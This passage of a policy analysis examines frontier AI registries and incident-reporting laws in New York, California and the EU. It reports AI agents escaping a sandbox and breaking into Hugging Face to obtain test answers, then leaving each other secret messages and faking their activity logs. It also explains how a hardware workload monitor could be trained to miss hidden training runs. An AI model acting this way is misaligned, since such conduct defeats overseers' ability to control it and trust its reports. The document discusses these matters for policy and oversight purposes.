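Developers compete on training methods and data, and would want to keep them secret from rivals. Under both versions of the proposal, developers would file these details in confidence. The 2023 version would share some other information with the public, while the 2024 version would let the public check only whether a model was registered. The stricter rule protects companies well, but it would prevent outsiders from auditing the registry. Nearly everything known about compliance with clinical trial rules comes from researchers who downloaded the public record. Officials running a confidential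 registry would have to measure its coverage and accuracy themselves.

A registry would be a target for thieves because it would collect the secrets of rival laboratories in one place. McKernon and colleagues note that entries could reveal where the hardware is, who has access to a model, and which dangerous abilities testers found. They say the government should secure the registry to international standards and require only the information it needs. Collecting less is the better protection, but their own list includes a description of each model's security measures, which would be very useful to a spy.

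Reporting takes staff time and could delay releases. The proposal limits this burden by asking mostly for information that developers already have, and by requiring updates every six months instead of every quarter. The objection is weaker for frontier models than it was for clinical trials, where the least experienced sponsors had the worst record of reporting on time. Companies that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay staff to file reports. The objection would be stronger if falling costs brought small firms above the threshold.

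Friedman's worry that registration turns into licensing applies to this proposal more than its supporters admit. Under the 2023 version, it would be illegal to use a model removed from the registry, so the government could take models off the market. The stated ground for removal is poor disclosure, not danger, so the scheme falls short of licensing. But Hadfield and colleagues openly call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers want it. That openness makes it unfair to accuse them of introducing licensing by stealth, but someone who opposes licensing still has good reason to oppose a registry that would make it easier.

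American courts limit the government's power to compel speech, but they are more lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts about what it sells. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A frontier model registry is easier to defend, because a company's address or a count of computing operations is a fact, and a confidential filing isn't published. A requirement to publish an account of how the company judges catastrophic risks is more open to challenge as compelled speech.

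### The 2023 American order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created something close to a confidential federal registry. Companies had to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to McKernon and colleagues, the reports had to cover how the company protected training against sophisticated threats, who owned the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they were secured, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

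The order went further than the 2024 proposal in one respect, because the government would learn about a model before its training finished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export control bureau proposed quarterly reports that would also cover companies' plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized its rule. No model had met the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote, so the order produced little evidence about whether such reporting works.

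### Notification in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the Commission, even though the model would not count as a frontier model in New York.

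The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it sets no date for the first edition. The list omits the more sensitive details. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the compute used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Hadfield and colleagues had criticised the 2023 draft of the Act because it would have put details of such models in a public database. The final version is closer to their proposal because it publishes a list of names and keeps the files behind it confidential. Unlike their proposal, it also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the listed models.

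### New York's register of developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed those changes in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the first text placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

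A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the register. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). These developers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the registration duty. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must contain:

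- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, as described below;
- the names and details of three contacts, one main and two in reserve, for government inquiries.

Which owners a developer must name depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is privately held or listed on a stock exchange. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a listed one must name only those who own at least 50%. For example, a private laboratory with four outside investors holding 30%, 12%, 6% and 3% would have to name the first three. If it then listed its shares, it might not have to name anyone, although federal securities rules would still require holders of more than 5% to disclose their stakes. The state therefore learns most about private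 companies, whose ownership is usually harder to find out.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. The ownership trigger is odd, because the statute does not require the statement to name any models. A company could release ten models between renewals without having to update the statement.

The public will see a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law leaves unclear whether the list will include their addresses and owners. Customers will be able to use the list to confirm that a company has registered, but not that a particular model is registered, and the law does not require them to check. McKernon and colleagues wanted the public to be able to search by model because they were relying on customers to refuse unregistered models.

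New York's register is therefore a list of companies. The table compares the statement with the model registry McKernon and colleagues proposed, and with the other documents the same law requires.

| Information | McKernon and colleagues' proposal | New York's disclosure statement | Other documents under New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's names and addresses | Yes | Yes | Website and a way to get in touch |
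| Owners | Possible extra | Yes | No |
| Individual models | Yes | No | Report on the company's website |
| Compute, size and training data | Yes | No | No |
| Results of safety tests | Yes, for tests the developer ran | No | Summary on the company's website, for large developers |
| Security measures | Yes | No | Described on the company's website, for large developers |
| Risks from models in internal use | No | No | Confidential summary to the state |

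The register is also a registration in Friedman's sense, even though developers may not operate without one, because Section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a complete and truthful statement from a developer that has paid. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 a year for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer does not transmit a required document, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Wiley's lawyers read these penalties as covering the disclosure statement too.

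### Who is left off the list

A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but less than $500 million in revenue does not have to register, however powerful its models are. The law counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2027 will not qualify as large until 2028. The revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, and the threshold of 10^26 operations alone excludes most small firms.

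The law is stricter about critical safety incidents, which every frontier developer must report, large or not. The office may therefore first learn of a smaller developer after something has gone wrong, when it would most want to have a contact already on file.

DWT points out that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law. This is New York's biggest difference from China, which also requires an app built on a filed model to register. New York's list may cover more of the organisations that could build something dangerous, provided they also have high sales, but it covers far less of what the public uses.

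### What else goes to the office

The new office will receive more informative documents than the disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they establish, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can also send reports to the office, which may review them but does not have to.

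The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and had not yet used it, the developer might have nothing to report under this heading.

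Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and DWT suggests that clients consider negotiating a less frequent one. These could be the most valuable documents the office receives, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only for its own research, as they can a released one, and a registry that begins at public release would not include it.

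Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office can share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report of anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The office may have to keep these figures very general, because there are so few large developers that even anonymised details could identify a company.

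Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its own website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must separately publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why where possible and keep the full text for five years.

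A reader who wanted to compare models would have to visit each company's site, and still could not find the compute or training data, because the law requires neither. The office could fix much of this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including having developers submit their frameworks, and section 1428 lets it decide what else the disclosure statement must contain. If it asked developers to list each frontier model with its compute and a link to the transparency report, New York would have a basic model registry, extended much as China's was.

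### California, Illinois and Congress

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York copied SB 53's thresholds and most of its wording on frameworks and transparency reports. California also requires developers to send the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk assessments. It does not require a disclosure statement, so a developer need not identify itself to the state until it has something to report.

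Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A developer that operates in both states will probably prepare one report to meet the shorter deadline. California gave its agency no broad power to add requirements, according to DWT, so its list of filings is likely to change only when the legislature acts. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027.

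If several states collect confidential reports, each may have only part of the relevant information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law would allow this because the office can send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion.

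Federal law has no equivalent register. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that went well beyond registration. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data and weights on request. Violations would have carried a fine of at least $1 million a day, and developers that did not take part would have been barred from deploying their models. Congress has not enacted the bill, and the executive order of June 2026 left federal evaluation voluntary.

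The Trump administration is more interested in limiting what the states do. An earlier executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks New York's and California's laws could be prime targets. New York's law lets the office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict, as long as developers send the state copies of their reports. This option doesn't cover registration, so developers using it would still have to file their names, addresses and owners with the state.

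## Could a frontier registry catch developers who stay out or file falsely?

New York should find it easy to get every covered company onto its register of frontier developers, because these companies are few and well known. If OpenAI failed to file, reporters would probably notice within days. The register is much less useful for catching developers that the law does not cover, and no state has yet shown that it can check what registered companies report about their models.

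### Who can lawfully stay off the list

Besides laboratories with too little revenue, the law leaves out companies whose best models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a list from about mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI used public information to estimate that training took 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both among the strongest models of their time. Both companies have to register anyway. But a newcomer that matched GPT-4.5 today with a more efficient method would fall well below the threshold and could sell its model in New York without registering.

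Modified open models are another gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, for example so that it no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks. New York's law does not cover companies that only modify someone else's model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that countless open models are already free to download, many of them from overseas. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Wiener bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that bill would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 and New York's law bind only developers.

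Foreign developers have to register if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York and have enough revenue. A Chinese company that sold a chatbot to New Yorkers would probably have to register. It is less clear whether a company that only posted a model's weights online would count as deploying it there. The state would also struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no American office or bank account.

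A company that uses its models only internally must still join New York's register, because the duty begins with development, but its disclosure statement does not name the models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had turned off its usual safety filters for the test and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. If New York's register had existed then, it would have listed OpenAI's addresses and owners but nothing about the unreleased model.

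The quarterly summaries of internal risk are supposed to fill this gap. California's duty, as quoted on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, covers a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum standards, a duty of this kind rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that such reports cover what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safety measures it has and who oversees it. A state that adopted a list like this would find it easier to recognise an empty report.

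### Finding the developers who should be on it

Few companies would belong on a list of frontier developers. When Epoch AI searched for the largest models, it checked recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. Anthropic's models also made Epoch's list, which brings the total to eight companies. A journalist could compare those names with New York's public list in January. A missing name would not prove a violation, since the company may have trained nothing above 10^26 operations, but it would be a good reason to ask the company about it.

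Models are harder to count because developers seldom publish their compute. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By about the middle of that year, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25, the European threshold. Only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26, though eight others had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. For 2030 it projects 235. These projections date from May 2025, and outsiders cannot replace them with an exact current count.

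The uncertainty is greatest near the threshold, where it matters most. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI can infer the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 10^26 operations could easily have taken 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26, and only the second would be a frontier model in New York. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 could have taken anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The method also starts from models that companies have announced, so it misses unannounced ones, just as searching medical journals for unregistered trials misses those that were never published.

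Cloud providers have better information about the customers who rent their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's total compute from billing and usage records:

compute = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilization for 120 days (about 1.04 × 10^7 seconds). The total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. If the customer splits the job evenly between two providers, each sees only 5.2 × 10^25. The proposal therefore recommends that providers share information and report to the Commerce Department's export control bureau twice a year.

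Billing records do not show what a customer did with the chips. A company could use 10^26 operations answering users' questions without training anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, the software would flag many customers wrongly if few were training models. Suppose officials ran it on 1,000 large customers, 20 of whom were training large models, and it misjudged 5% of each group. It would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980.

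Cloud records are also little use for checking Google or Microsoft, which run their own clouds, but chip sales data could help. By the arithmetic in the previous section, 20,000 chips can perform more than 10^26 operations in about five months, and few companies buy that many. Epoch AI publishes free data on AI companies and on more than 170 types of AI chip, which an analyst could use to estimate how much compute a company's purchases could provide. A list of possible developers made this way would include many buyers that only run models, and it would miss chips that were transferred after the first sale.

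Together, these records would give a state a decent estimate of how many developers should be registered, but New York requires only developers to register. The office would need cloud and chip companies to share their records voluntarily, or federal officials to share what they collect.

### Checking what companies file

The disclosure statement is the easiest document to check, because the office can compare names, addresses and owners with company records. Claims about a model's compute, test results or safeguards are much harder to check.

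Outside estimates of compute would expose only large lies, but an inspector with physical access could do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no access to a company's software. It uses a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to measure the current supplied to GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of this current and fitted a statistical model to the work that an operator might declare, idling and answering queries. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded windows of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared work, the method detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

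The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 20,000 chips had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 55,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. A more serious weakness is that the company supplies the recording of normal work. If it trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. The method also cannot show how many operations a training run used or whether the resulting model is safe. It is a promising experiment, but a regulator could not rely on it in 2026.

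Checking a developer's test results requires someone to repeat the tests or examine the records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, METR's report revealed that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The public learned a great deal from the report, but OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. SB 53 doesn't require the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have.

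Employees may know about things that invited evaluators are not shown. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that in September 2026 New York's attorney general publicised a portal for tech workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Yet CSIS found that New York's law, unlike most comparable frameworks, has no whistleblower protections. California's law has them, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who knows that a filing is false may therefore have good reason to hesitate before reporting it, even where a portal exists.

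The easiest check is to compare a company's documents with each other over time. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes that developers made to their safety frameworks, much as researchers did with changed trial outcomes. Anyone with saved copies of the documents can do this. It can expose a broken or altered promise, but not a false statement that the company repeats consistently.

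### What a violation costs

A company that ignores New York's registration duty for a year faces a fine of $365,000. That is 0.073% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.0018% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The table compares this fine with the maximum fines that the attorneys general of New York and California can seek. The California figure comes from ZwillGen, a law firm.

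| Violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York: no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 0.073% |
| New York: first violation in a case by the attorney general | $1 million | 0.2% |
| New York: each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% |
| California: each violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% |

New York's daily fine is better designed than the FDA's in one respect. Under the *Large frontier developer disclosure* section of N.Y. General Business Law, the fine depends on how many days the company failed to file, so a slow official does not reduce it, as can happen with the FDA's fine for late trial results. The New York office can also recover the company's unpaid share of the office's running costs. Large developers split those costs, so each one that stays out may raise its competitors' bills, which gives them a reason to report it.

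The fine is probably large enough to make companies file. The disclosure statement requires little that a large company would mind telling the state, so staying out would save almost nothing and attract attention. The fine is a much weaker deterrent to false statements about a model, because a company might lie to avoid a delayed release that could cost it far more than $1 million. According to EconoTimes, the attorney general handles these cases and can sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's own framework.

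New York is still hiring the people who would bring such cases. On 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the registration portal opened, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the registration office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the AI law, with a leader chosen and other hiring under way. A handful of staff can keep a list of about ten companies, but they would have trouble questioning those companies' engineers about quarterly risk summaries. The new unit also has to enforce other AI safety laws.

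### California's first year

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making misleading statements about doing so. It took effect a year before New York's law, so it provides the first evidence on whether a state can enforce such promises.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that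 it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty seems to have followed.

OpenAI may have been honest about what it meant. But if a company can decide what its promise means in the report that accompanies the release, the promise does not bind it much. The trial registries had the same problem when registered outcomes were so vague that almost any result would fit.

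The Hugging Face attack then tested the duty to report incidents. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that only the rule on models that deceive their developers could have applied. That rule requires an increase in catastrophic risk, and they consider it doubtful that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage showed one. They object that officials often need the report to decide whether an incident is that serious. This objection is hard to answer, and it also applies to New York and Illinois, which use the same definition.

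At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first official figures are still to come, since annual reports from the emergency office and the attorney general are due only from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

California did eventually sue OpenAI over the attack, but apparently not under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes only claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state learned the full number from an investigation in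 which it had served a subpoena, not from routine reports. Alabama has no frontier AI law like California's, yet the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena to OpenAI in August.

Developers' response was also mixed to AB 2013, another Californian disclosure law, which requires them to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents soon after the law took effect. OpenAI's was short and general, and Google used one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube. Only Anthropic tried to cover every required item, and its document was much more informative than the other two.

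*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued before the law took effect that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. They describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safeguards while letting government check them, and as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. Events in 2026 mostly support ARI. The known allegations came from a watchdog group reading public documents, a company disclosing its own incident and an investigation after the event. However, Ziosi and colleagues could reply that the Midas Project was able to compare OpenAI's conduct with a framework only because OpenAI had published one, and that SB 53 makes such frameworks compulsory.

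### How far the comparison with clinical trials holds

Auditors of clinical trials rely on a plan, an end date and a named primary outcome. A model has no natural end date because its developer keeps revising it. Companies also combine models with each other and with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models with their safety filters off, so an accurate registry entry for each model in its normal form would not have described the system used in the attack.

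Regular reports suit AI better than a single entry that the developer updates when something changes. Arnold and Llerena write that evaluators such as METR favour periodic reports because they remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. New York's quarterly summaries fit this approach, though its disclosure statement can go two years without an update.

Naming the test in advance would work well in a frontier registry. A developer can state before testing which score would trigger which safeguard, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might not have arisen if OpenAI had defined long-term independence beforehand. Permanent public copies of every version of a document would also help, because researchers who study unannounced changes would no longer depend on someone having saved the old one.

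Compliance percentages are much less useful for AI than for clinical trials. An on-time reporting rate of 41% among 4,209 trials shows a widespread problem. If nine of ten frontier developers register, coverage is 90%, but the tenth could have the most dangerous model. Having so few developers also makes them easier to check. The FDA has to work out by hand which of thousands of trials the law covers, while New York's officials could telephone every large developer in a day.

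The reasons for poor compliance are also likely to differ. Many trial sponsors failed to report because they were inexperienced or had not assigned anyone the job, which a reminder can fix. Frontier developers have lawyers who will meet the deadlines, but the documents that OpenAI and Google posted under AB 2013 suggest that the filings will contain very little, which a reminder can't fix.
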